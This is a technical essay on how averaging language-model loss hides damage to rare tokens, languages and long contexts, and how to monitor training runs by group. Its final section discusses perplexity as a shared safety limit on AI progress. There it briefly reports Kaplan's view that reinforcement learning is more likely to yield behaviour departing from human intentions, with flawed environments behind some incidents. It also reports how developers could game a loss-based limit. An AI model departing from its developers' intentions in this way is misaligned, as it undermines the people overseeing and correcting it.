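Most words near the end of a long report are predictable from the sentence they are in, so a token's position alone does not show whether a model uses distant text. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a strong reference model to find the tokens that do depend on it. The paper computes the log-probability of each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. In a collection of government reports, the full text raised the log-probability of fewer than 10% of tokens by more than 2 nats, which means they became over seven times as probable.

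Fang and colleagues kept only the tokens that passed and that the reference model also predicted well with the full text, which removes tokens that are hard under any conditions. They called the perplexity on these tokens LongPPL. To check the selection, they had the model find a number in a long list and report it in a full sentence. Perplexity on the number correlated closely with accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence was almost unrelated to it. Because digits are common tokens, splitting tokens by frequency would not have singled out the number.

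They then compared nine models on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts. The correlation between score and perplexity was −0.18 for ordinary perplexity and −0.96 for LongPPL. With nine models, the first estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about −0.75 to 0.55), while the second is much more precise (about −0.99 to −0.82).

This imprecision may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether perplexity reflects long-text ability. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA 2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for long texts. The controlled study of context extension, however, found that lower perplexity generally went with better task results, at least for methods that do not approximate attention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*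 (2025) lists several papers that found no correlation and two more recent ones that defend perplexity, including the LongPPL paper. Ordinary perplexity probably carries some information about long-text ability, but that ability is irrelevant to most of the tokens it averages over.

LongPPL can also distinguish designs with nearly identical ordinary loss. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard Transformer with six more efficient designs, in which half of the layers use a running summary or a form of attention that needs less compute. The validation-loss curves of all seven nearly coincided. Their LongPPL differed widely early in training, and was especially bad for a design whose efficient layers could attend to the last 2,048 tokens. The paper's explanation is that this window is wide enough for most predictions,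 so the remaining layers get little training signal to search further back. The gaps shrank with more training. A developer who compared short runs by validation loss would have missed that the designs were learning to use distant text at very different speeds.

LongPPL also tracks long-text ability within a single training run. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.22-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens from a mixture weighted towards long texts. LongPPL kept falling as scores on a test of long-text retrieval and reasoning rose. The researchers also computed perplexity on tokens that distant text does not help predict, to distinguish changes in long-text ability from general changes.

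But a split that suits one purpose can be worse than the plain average for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used short texts to compare ways of judging styles of step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the results, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62.

### Sources and languages

How much a language counts in the average loss depends on how much of the held-out text is in that language and how many tokens the tokeniser splits its words into.

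Splitting the loss by token frequency is a poor substitute for splitting it by language. A common Telugu word is rare in a mostly English collection, so it falls in the same frequency band as obscure English surnames. If the loss on that band rises, the developer cannot tell whether the model has become worse at Telugu or at surnames.

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma, a collection of held-out text from 546 English-language and programming domains, to expose such differences. They found that models trained only on general web crawls fitted many of these domains unevenly.

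The choice of training settings can also favour one source over another. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the length of the text windows used in training and measured the loss on three data sets. The best window was 512 tokens for the Penn Treebank, 2,048 for LAMBADA and 8,192 for WikiSPAN. The Penn Treebank has the shortest examples and WikiSPAN has the longest. The window with the lowest combined loss would be a compromise that suits some sources better than others, and the combined loss would not show which sources did worse as a result.

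Further training can also help one language and harm another, as in the Korean runs by Han and colleagues. On held-out text with half its tokens from Korean and half from English and code, the average loss would have fallen by 0.09 nats. With 70% of the tokens from English and code, the average would have barely changed, even though the model had become clearly worse at most of the text. Measuring the loss separately for each language would have revealed this harm.

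### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, then check that its overall accuracy has held steady. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compressed image classifiers by pruning them, which means setting many of their parameters to zero. Overall accuracy changed little, but the pruned and original networks disagreed on a small subset of images, and pruning disproportionately hurt performance on unusual and under-represented images.

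Language models show a similar pattern across languages. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, tested models whose parameters were stored with fewer digits. Performance fell most in languages written in non-Latin scripts. For Japanese, scores on automatic tests fell by 1.7% on average, but human evaluators using realistic prompts reported a drop of 16.0%. The two percentages measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but they suggest that even a separate score for each language can miss harm if the test uses the wrong tasks.

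*Saying, Not Knowing* found that a compressed model can still use a rare word that it can no longer define, so splitting the loss by token frequency would reveal only part of the damage.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Splitting the loss by position, source or language requires a label for every token occurrence. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) instead derives the groups from the training run. Its method, POLCA, divides each change in loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters, then clusters the text samples whose losses changed together. In synthetic arithmetic and English text, it found clusters that corresponded to recognisable skills and showed sudden improvements hidden by the overall loss curve.

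Olsson and colleagues had used a simpler version of this idea. They recorded every checkpoint's loss on 10,000 token occurrences and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in which those losses rose and fell together. Each multi-layer model's path through these patterns turned abruptly when induction heads formed. They could see that something had changed without knowing about repeated phrases beforehand, but they had to read individual passages to find out what.

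Listing the occurrences whose loss rose most always produces a group that appears to have got worse. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good and the loss at each occurrence differs between them only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The worst 1% of occurrences will still show an average rise of about 1.3 nats. To rule out chance, a developer has to find the same damage in fresh text or in another model. Fresh text helps only if the developer can describe the group well enough to find more examples, which Xia and colleagues could not do for their worsening occurrences.

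Combining every available label does not solve the problem either. Twenty frequency bands, 50 languages and 11 position bins make 11,000 groups, so a million held-out tokens would give each group about 90 on average. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the mean loss of a group that size would have a standard error of about 0.3 nats. Hundreds of groups would seem to have worsened by chance, and the groups would still miss any kind of text that no label describes.

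In the MiniMax case, the group that mattered was tokens the model had learned in pretraining but that were almost absent from the fine-tuning data. This group is easy to identify from two lists of token counts, but MiniMax searched its fine-tuning data for the missing token only after users noticed that the model could not write a singer's name.

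## Should a model be trained on a rebalanced loss?

Most language models should not be trained on the token-balanced loss, even if the average loss neglects rare tokens. The balanced loss rewards a model for predicting rare words far more often than they occur. Pinto and colleagues used it only as a measurement and trained their models on the average loss. Milder reweighting has improved results in several experiments, with little loss of performance on common tokens.

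### What the balanced loss rewards

Let P(v | x) be the true probability that type v follows context x, and let P(v) be the type's share of all text. The balanced loss weights each occurrence of v in proportion to 1/P(v). Averaged over everything that can follow x, the loss in that context is therefore proportional to

Σ_v [P(v | x) / P(v)] × (−ln p(v | x))

where p(v | x) is the model's prediction. A sum of this form is smallest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the factors in front of the logarithms, so the best prediction is

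p(v | x) = [P(v | x) / P(v)] / Σ_u [P(u | x) / P(u)]

Under the average loss, the factors are P(v | x), and the best prediction is the true probability. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) use the same formula in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* for classifiers whose classes differ in frequency.

Suppose that only two words can follow a certain context:

| | Common word | Rare word |
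|---|---|---|
| Share of all text | 5% | 0.001% |
| True probability in this context | 99% | 1% |
| True probability ÷ share of text | 19.8 | 1,000 |
| Best prediction under the balanced loss | 1.9% | 98.1% |

A model with the lowest possible balanced loss would give the rare word a probability of 98%, although it is the correct next word only 1% of the time. The average loss in this context would rise from 0.056 nats to 3.90. The model would rank the rare word first in any such context where it is correct more than about once in 5,000 times.

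The model would be badly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, words given a probability of 10% are correct about 10% of the time. Calibration matters because programs often generate text by sampling from a model's probabilities, and this model would produce the rare word almost every time.

The distortion disappears where the context allows only one next word, because that word gets a probability of 1 under either loss. Pinto and colleagues' models had memorised their film reviews, so training on the balanced loss would have barely changed their best predictions. Ordinary text usually allows several next words, so the distortion usually remains.

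Equal weights make more sense in image classification than in language modelling. A program that identifies animals should recognise a rare species even if the training photographs contain few of them. A language model has to predict text in which some words are more common than others.

### When a higher balanced loss is an improvement

The same formula means that the balanced loss, used as a measurement, can rise when a model's predictions improve. Suppose a model gives the rare word 5% in the example above, and further training corrects this to 1%. The average loss in this context falls from 0.081 to 0.056 nats. The balanced loss, scaled so that the weights in this context sum to 1, rises from 2.94 to 4.52 nats.

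The balanced loss can rise even when a model learns something useful. At the start of training, both the average loss and the balanced loss are about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 types. If the model then learns only how frequent each type is, and the frequencies follow a Zipf curve, the average loss falls to 7.6 nats but the balanced loss rises to 12.3.

A developer therefore has to read the balanced loss beside the average loss. Even together, they may not show whether a model has forgotten a rare word or stopped overpredicting it. To help distinguish these cases, a developer can compare the word's average predicted probability over all positions with its actual frequency, as Kar does.

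### Logit adjustment

A developer can get balanced predictions from an ordinary model without retraining it. Menon and colleagues use a method called logit adjustment, which subtracts τ × ln P(v) from the score, or logit, of each class, where τ controls the strength of the correction. The correction raises the rare word's probability from 1% to 98% with τ = 1, and to 2.3% with τ = 0.1.

The researchers also built the correction into the training loss. They tested both versions on image collections where some classes were much rarer than others, and averaged the error rates of the classes. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, applying the correction after training reduced the error from 38.7% to 34.0%, and building it into the loss reduced it to 33.6%. The small difference suggests that the ordinary classifier had already learned most of what it needed to recognise rare classes.

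An older correction divides each class's scores by the length of its output vector, assuming that common classes have longer vectors. Menon and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained by gradient descent with momentum, but not with Adam. The correction is therefore a doubtful choice for language models, which developers usually train with Adam.

### How much do milder weights distort predictions?

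If a loss gives each occurrence of type v a fixed weight w_v, the best prediction is proportional to w_v × P(v | x). Only the ratios between the weights matter, and smaller ratios distort the probabilities less. Focal loss, a method from object detection, instead weights each prediction by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gave the correct answer. It reduces the weight of easy predictions, and γ controls by how much. In the two-word example, the options compare as follows:

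| Weight on each prediction | Best probability for the rare word | Average loss in this context (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 0.056 |
| 1 for the common word, 2.72 for the rare one | 2.7% | 0.063 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 7.3% | 0.101 |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 42% | 0.54 |
| Inverse frequency (balanced loss) | 98% | 3.90 |

All the unequal weights in this table depend on which word is correct. A weight that depends only on the context is safer, because it multiplies every term for that context by the same number and leaves the best prediction unchanged. It still affects training, since a model of limited size will fit the heavily weighted contexts more closely.

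### MiLe Loss

*MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a weight of this safer kind. Su, Wu and colleagues first measured how well Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA model predicted tokens of different frequencies. The most frequent types, which cover 80% of the text, had a perplexity of about 4.4 (a loss of about 1.5 nats). The types covering the next 15% had a perplexity of 13.9 (about 2.6 nats), and those covering the last 5% had 15.8 (about 2.8 nats). A table in the paper gives slightly lower perplexities. The last two groups have similar losses, so frequency alone is a rough guide to difficulty.

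MiLe Loss measures difficulty by the entropy of the prediction, which is low when a few words share nearly all the probability and high when the model spreads it widely:

H = −Σ_v p(v | x) × ln p(v | x)

weight = (1 + H)^γ

With γ = 1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 types, the entropy-based weight ranges from 1 to about 11.4. After "I like playing", a model may reasonably divide its probability among "basketball", "football" and "golf". Focal loss treats whichever word comes next as difficult because its probability is low, but the entropy of the model's prediction is the same whichever word follows.

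If the training program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, the true probabilities remain the best prediction. If the gradient also passes through the weight, the model can lower its loss by being slightly overconfident. In the example, the loss would then be lowest when the model predicts 0.8% for the rare word instead of 1%.

Su and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each and tested them on eight sets of common-sense questions. The table gives the change in average accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points:

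| Parameters | No examples in the prompt | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million | +0.79 | +1.15 | +1.24 |
| 1.2 billion | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.87 |
| 6.7 billion | +0.38 | +0.69 | +1.02 |

All nine changes are positive, but they come from only three pairs of models, and the paper doesn't report the spread between seeds. The largest model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, also rose from 17.1% to 20.6% with no examples in the prompt. After training on 200 billion tokens, its gain on the common-sense tests with five examples was 1.33 points.

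Focal loss did slightly better on average than MiLe Loss at 1.2 billion parameters. Its lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored about 62% there, the same as a model that always answers "yes".

At 6.7 billion parameters, training on the rebalanced loss raised perplexity slightly on the most frequent types and lowered it noticeably on the other two groups. Overall perplexity rose from 5.473 to 5.492, which adds 0.003 nats to the average loss. Stronger weights raised the average loss more, by 0.14 nats at a γ of 5.

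Noisy text is a more serious concern. A model is uncertain about gibberish as well as difficult prose, so MiLe Loss may give garbled passages extra weight. Su and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test for it.

### Frequency weights in translation

Translation researchers have tested weights based directly on token frequency. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Token-level Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation*, first tried focal loss on Chinese-to-English translation. It lowered the BLEU score by 1.10 points on sentences with mostly common words and hardly changed it on sentences with more rare words. When 1 was added to every weight, the scores instead rose by 0.09 and 0.58 points, respectively.

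The researchers concluded that no token's weight should fall below 1. A better explanation may be that adding 1 narrows the ratios between the weights, since Adam largely cancels the effect of multiplying them all by the same number.

Gu and colleagues' final method trains a model normally, then continues training at a low learning rate with each token's loss weighted between 1 and 2.72. One version gives the largest weights to the rarest tokens, and the other gives them to moderately rare tokens because the very rarest may be errors in the data. They compared both versions with two methods that don't change the loss but show the model more sentences containing rare words. The baseline received the same extra training with equal weights.

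| Method | BLEU, mostly common words | BLEU, middle group | BLEU, more rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (baseline) | 50.88 | 43.06 | 34.90 |
| Largest weights on the rarest tokens | 0.00 | +0.24 | +1.55 |
| Largest weights on moderately rare tokens | +0.19 | +0.25 | +1.68 |
| Repeating rare-word sentences three times | −1.11 | −0.43 | +0.87 |
| Extra training on the third of sentences with the rarest words | −1.03 | −0.38 | +0.95 |

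These results are good evidence that small weights can improve translations, but the model's probabilities may not have become more accurate. A translation program searches for one highly probable sentence, so it tends to output a common word even where a rarer one has a fair chance of being right. In the baseline's output, the rarest 30% of types made up 0.48% of tokens, compared with 1.47% in human translations. Raising the probability of rare words counteracts this bias.

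Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bilingual Mutual Information Based Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation* that frequency in the target language is too crude a guide because it ignores the source sentence. They base each target word's weight on how strongly it is associated with the source words. They report better translations than with the earlier weights on an English–German and a Chinese–English test.

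### Recent tests in language models

The most direct recent test of token weights gives mixed results. In *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, Li, Larson and Leach (2026) fine-tuned five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. They weighted the loss with TF-IDF, a document-search formula that multiplies a word's count in a passage by a factor that is larger for words found in few passages.

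Perplexity on new text improved in five of six set-ups. The models also repeated shorter stretches of their training text word for word, which was the main aim. But the share of questions they answered with exactly the right words fell in all six, by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The paper treats these drops as negligible, although their consistent direction suggests a small but real decline in accuracy.

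The test also provides little evidence about rare words, because the formula favours words repeated within a passage, which can be rare but are often common. Suppose "the" appears 13 times in a 256-token passage and at least once in each of the 127 other passages the program compares. Before scaling, "the" has a weight of 13, while a word that appears once in this passage and in none of the others has a weight of 5.2.

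*Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (2025) rebalances the training of a different kind of model, which learns by filling in hidden words. The method hides rare words more often, with weights softened to keep the rarest from dominating. This can distort probabilities much as frequency weights do, because a gap in the text becomes a hint that the missing word is rare.

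In recommendation systems, accurate probabilities may matter less than the order of the suggestions. *Beyond Uniform Token Training* (2026) gives rare tokens larger weights in a system that represents each product as a short sequence of tokens, because similar products may differ in only one or two rare tokens.

### Worst-group training

Another approach is to train on whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which groups reasoning problems by difficulty, states the objective as

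minimise over the model's parameters: the maximum over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the mean loss of group g. The maximum can change from step to step, so the program usually keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group does badly.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa et al., 2019) applied this idea to topics. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. Worst-group training on the same mixture lowered the second model's perplexity by 5.5 points, half of the difference. When the training text contained only reviews, worst-group training at its most cautious setting gave a perplexity about 2 points higher than ordinary training did.

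The results depended heavily on the choice of groups. When the method could pick out any set of sentences, perplexity exceeded 80 because the worst sentences were often garbled. The method also needed a baseline for each topic. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so without baselines, training focused almost entirely on news. Frequency bands would have the same problem because rare words are usually harder to predict, even for an excellent model. A developer would therefore need to compare each band's loss with the loss a good model could achieve.

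DoReMi, a method for choosing the mixture of pretraining text, uses a reference model for this comparison. It applies worst-group training to a small model, then uses the resulting weights to set the mixture for a large one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that such weights can swing widely when the model trains on each text only once, because the loss on each source is noisy. Outliers also remain a problem, and *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that discards some of the highest-loss samples.

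### Remedies that leave the loss alone

Adding text that naturally contains rare words gives the model real examples of how people use them. Su and colleagues object that extra documents add common tokens along with the rare ones. Their objection holds for rare words scattered across many subjects, but an extra Telugu article considerably raises the share of Telugu tokens.

The harm to common tokens depends on how much text the developer adds. In the experiments by Oren and colleagues, perplexity on reviews improved slightly when news made up 30% of the mixture and became much worse once news exceeded 60%. The number of training steps was fixed, so every news sentence replaced a review. The translation results suggest that repeating old sentences works less well than adding new text. MiniMax's copying exercises needed little extra text, but how much they harm the model's other abilities is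 unknown.

Changing the optimiser may help rare tokens without hurting common ones. In Kar's small model, giving Adam a longer memory nearly eliminated the bias against rare tokens and also lowered the overall test loss. With the shorter memory, AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, was also biased and predicted rare tokens at about 11% of their true frequency. Muon also lowered the average loss in the experiments on rare facts. These results don't show how much rare tokens would gain in a large pretraining run.

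A smaller vocabulary also helps the rarest words, but it measurably hurts common words. In Chung and Kim's 85-million-parameter models, going from the largest vocabulary to the smallest raised the average loss about twelve times as much as MiLe Loss did and lowered benchmark accuracy.

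## How should a training run be monitored?

A developer can catch most damage to rare tokens by measuring each checkpoint's loss on the same held-out text and comparing the loss on each group of tokens with that group's loss in a healthy run. Most of the work is choosing the text and deciding how large a difference deserves attention.

### The reference text

The text needs to contain each token type often enough for the mean loss in each frequency band to be precise. Suppose a band has 1,000 types with 20 occurrences each, and the loss on a single occurrence has a standard deviation of 3 nats. If the 20,000 predictions are independent, the band's mean loss has a standard error of 3/√20,000, or 0.021 nats.

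Occurrences of a rare type usually cluster in a few documents. If they come in groups of b from the same document, and the losses within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (b − 1) × ρ). A correlation of 0.3 gives these values:

| Source of each type's 20 occurrences | Standard error of the band (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 documents | 0.021 |
| 4 documents with 5 each | 0.031 |
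| 1 document | 0.055 |

It is therefore better to take only one or two occurrences of a type from any one document. The formula also ignores the effect of documents that are hard throughout, which raise the loss on many types at once. To allow for both effects, a developer can draw documents at random with replacement, recompute the band's loss, and repeat this many times. The standard deviation of the recomputed losses is a realistic standard error.

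On the Zipf curve with 50,000 types, the rarest type occurs about once in 570,000 tokens, so a text needs 11.4 million tokens to contain it 20 times on average. At that length, nearly half of the rarest types would appear fewer than 20 times by chance, so 20 million tokens is a safer choice. A vocabulary of 200,000 types would need 51 million tokens to reach the same average.

Selecting held-out documents that contain rare types reduces the amount of text needed to measure the loss on those types, but the average loss on the selected documents no longer represents ordinary writing. It is better to keep a random sample for the average loss and a separate sample, enriched in rare types, for the loss in the rare bands.

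The developer should also set quotas for each language and source. A language that makes up 1% of a 20-million-token reference text has 200,000 tokens, which is enough to measure its average loss precisely but far too few to measure the loss on its rare words. The developer should build separate frequency bands for the main languages. The developer also has to remove copies of the reference text from the training data, since otherwise a low loss on a rare word may only mean that the model memorised the sentence.

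### What to record and what it costs

At every checkpoint, the developer records the average loss, the loss of each band, the token-balanced loss, and the loss for each language and source. Also saving the loss at every token occurrence lets the developer regroup the tokens later without rerunning the model. At four bytes each, 20 million losses take up 80 megabytes per checkpoint, so a hundred checkpoints take up 8 gigabytes, less than one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model.

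The measurement also adds little computation to a large run. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as predicting it, because calculating the gradient takes about twice as much as the prediction. Measuring the loss on 20 million tokens at 100 checkpoints therefore takes about as much computation as training on 0.67 billion tokens. That is 0.07% of a run on a trillion tokens and 0.002% of MiniMax-M2's 29.2 trillion. In a research run on 30 billion tokens it would be 2.2%, so a shorter text or fewer checkpoints would make sense.

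### Finding a baseline

During pretraining, the only sign of damage may be that loss falls more slowly, so a developer needs to know how fast the loss on rare tokens should fall. The best comparison is a second run on the same text with the suspect setting changed, but few developers can afford to train a very large model twice.

In fine-tuning, the original model is an already available baseline. For pretraining, smaller models are the practical substitute. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that the training-loss curves of models of different sizes fall on a single curve after a simple normalisation, if the developer scales the training settings by a particular recipe. A large run that deviated from this curve would deserve a closer look.

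The result concerns the overall training loss, which common tokens dominate. Before relying on it for rare tokens, a developer would have to check that the small models' loss curves also coincide within each frequency band. They may not, because model size can affect common and rare tokens differently.

### Setting an alarm

Band losses differ between healthy runs because of the random seed. To measure this variation, the developer can train several small models that differ only in their seeds and record each band's loss at the same training step. Suppose five runs have losses of 8.02, 8.05, 7.98, 8.01 and 8.04 nats on a rare band. The mean is 8.02 nats and the standard deviation is 0.027 nats. Each band needs its own standard deviation, because the average loss usually varies far less between seeds than the loss on a rare band does.

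A common rule flags any value more than two standard deviations above the mean. Even if the developer knew the mean and the spread exactly, this rule would flag a healthy band at 2.3% of checkpoints. With 20 independent bands, the chance of at least one false alarm at each checkpoint is 37%. Over 100 checkpoints, those bands would produce about 45 false alarms.

The simplest correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For an overall chance of 5%, the alarm thresholds are as follows, in standard deviations above the mean of five baseline runs:

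| Comparisons | Chance of a false alarm in each | Threshold if the spread is well known | Threshold if the spread comes from five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025% | 4.4 | 20 |

The last column grows so quickly because five runs can easily understate the true spread. In the example, 20 comparisons would set the alarm threshold at 8.19 nats, compared with 8.10 if the spread were well known. Training 20 seeds instead of five would lower the threshold for 20 comparisons from 6.1 to 3.3 standard deviations. These thresholds assume that the small models vary as much as the large one, which a developer usually cannot check.

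The correction is somewhat too strict, because losses in neighbouring bands and at successive checkpoints tend to be correlated. Even so, about 20 formal alarms is a sensible limit for most projects. They could cover the average loss, the token-balanced loss, ten frequency bands, and the main languages and sources. Hundreds of other groups can still be checked after an alarm goes off to help locate the damage.

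A second held-out text can show whether the higher loss is a real property of the model or an accident of the first sample. Even if the rise is real, an unlucky seed could have caused it, and only more runs with the same settings but different seeds can test that.

### Four readings

Together, the average loss and the token-balanced loss narrow down what has happened. In the readings below, a loss counts as rising or falling if it differs from the baseline by more than the alarm threshold, and as flat otherwise.

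If the average and token-balanced losses are both flat, broad damage is unlikely, but a few hundred token types may still have become much worse. Gains and losses may also cancel within a band. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues found that improvement in the average loss slows abruptly early in training. In larger models, the slowdown began at a lower loss and the later improvement was faster. They attribute the slowdown to "zero-sum learning", in which progress on some examples comes at the expense of others. When both losses have stopped falling, the saved losses at single occurrences can show whether the model has stopped changing or is improving some predictions while making others worse.

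A rise in the token-balanced loss alone suggests a change in the tail. The model may have forgotten rare types, or it may only have stopped overpredicting them. Comparing a band's predicted probability with its actual frequency helps distinguish the two. If the baseline gave the band twice its true frequency and the new model gives it the right amount, at least part of the rise comes from correcting the overprediction. If the new model gives it half its true frequency, the rise probably reflects damage.

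A higher loss on common tokens can raise the average loss and leave the balanced loss almost unchanged. Suppose the newline token makes up 4% of a text and its loss rises by 0.5 nats after the developer changes how documents are formatted. The average loss rises by 0.02 nats, while the balanced loss over 50,000 types rises by 0.00001. The band losses would show that the problem is among the most common tokens, and a list of those types with their mean losses would identify the newline.

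A falling average loss with a rising balanced loss is the most worrying combination, because the usual training curve then looks better than the baseline. Chung and Kim saw this pattern in their models with large vocabularies when they compared whole words. However, when a developer compares a model with its own earlier checkpoints, the combination can be normal at the start of training, while the model is learning which tokens are common.

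*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes how models learn common short word sequences early and then gradually refine their predictions of rare ones. Predictions of rare material should therefore still be improving late in pretraining, so a rising balanced loss is harder to explain away at that stage than earlier. In fine-tuning, a falling loss on the new text and a rising balanced loss on the reference text may be an acceptable trade-off for specialisation, depending on whether users need the affected words.

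### Checks that loss cannot replace

The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of existing text, but users have it generate new text, often with a sampling rule that discards improbable tokens. Developers should therefore also prompt the model to produce rare tokens and check whether it does.

It helps to test each token with two prompts, one that contains the word and asks the model to repeat it, and another that asks a question whose answer is the word. If the model fails only the question, it may lack the fact. If it also cannot repeat the word, missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure, and the developer should look at the token's output vector. Running the same prompts on the baseline model excludes words that the model could never write.

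A small random sample can miss many failures. If 300 randomly chosen tokens all pass, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but M2's vocabulary of 200,064 entries could still contain up to about 2,000 failures. Testing every entry, with replies of about 20 tokens each, would take about 4 million generated tokens. This is practical for a finished model, although many entries are fragments for which nobody could write a sensible question.

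For more frequent checks, the developer can focus on tokens that are common in the pretraining data but nearly absent from the fine-tuning data, and on tokens whose output vectors have rotated the most. Logging the gradient norm takes almost no extra computation and would reveal the steps that near-zero input vectors wipe out in gated models.

### What developers track

Outsiders know little about which separate losses the largest developers track. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share any loss data. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team preferred loss and perplexity to benchmarks as core metrics. The team saw pretraining as compression and wanted to know how well the model predicted unseen text. This explains why the team tracked held-out loss, but not whether they split it by token, language or source.

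Academic and non-profit groups have published more detailed measurements. For example, a developer could compute most of the figures above from Paloma's output, because it includes the count and mean loss of each token type.

### Perplexity as a public yardstick

In November 2026, Pachocki argued that perplexity, which is calculated from average loss, should also inform shared safety standards to limit how fast AI advances. Under this proposal, labs could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

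Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The post does not say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs respected it.

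KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists GPT-3.5, the oldest of the 13 OpenAI models with published figures, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

Such rapid progress can hide a lot of damage. Assuming the figures use natural logarithms, a 1-nat rise in loss on 1% of the tokens adds 0.01 to the average. Ordinary progress would have taken about five and a half months to cancel this at the earlier rate, but takes less than four weeks at the recent rate.

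Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit, none of them mainly about aggregation.

The first is that pretraining loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

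| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. Splitting the loss by token type would not help, because the loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

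Kaplan also objects that developers could easily evade the limit by changing the training method so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Averaging the loss over all tokens would make one version of this possible. If formatting tokens made up 10% of the test text, raising their loss by 0.3 nats would add 0.03 to the average, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Separate losses for different kinds of tokens would reveal that change, but they wouldn't reveal that a developer had made every prediction slightly less confident, so the objection still applies to a carefully divided loss.

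The third objection is that if limits apply only to pretraining, companies will have an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, even if the training loss is averaged better. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce behaviour that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

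Kaplan also cautions that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Aggregation matters more here, because an average over one company's code weights material differently from an average over another's mixture of text. Measuring loss on a shared text would make the weights the same, and measuring it per byte would remove much of the tokeniser's effect.

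Tokenisers may even distort comparisons within OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, an increase equal to more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

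Average loss has another weakness when used for a safety limit, because it dilutes improvements as well as damage. If text about virology made up 0.01% of a broad test set, a 1-nat improvement on that text would lower the average by only 0.0001 nats. A test set made only of source code would contain almost no virology text.

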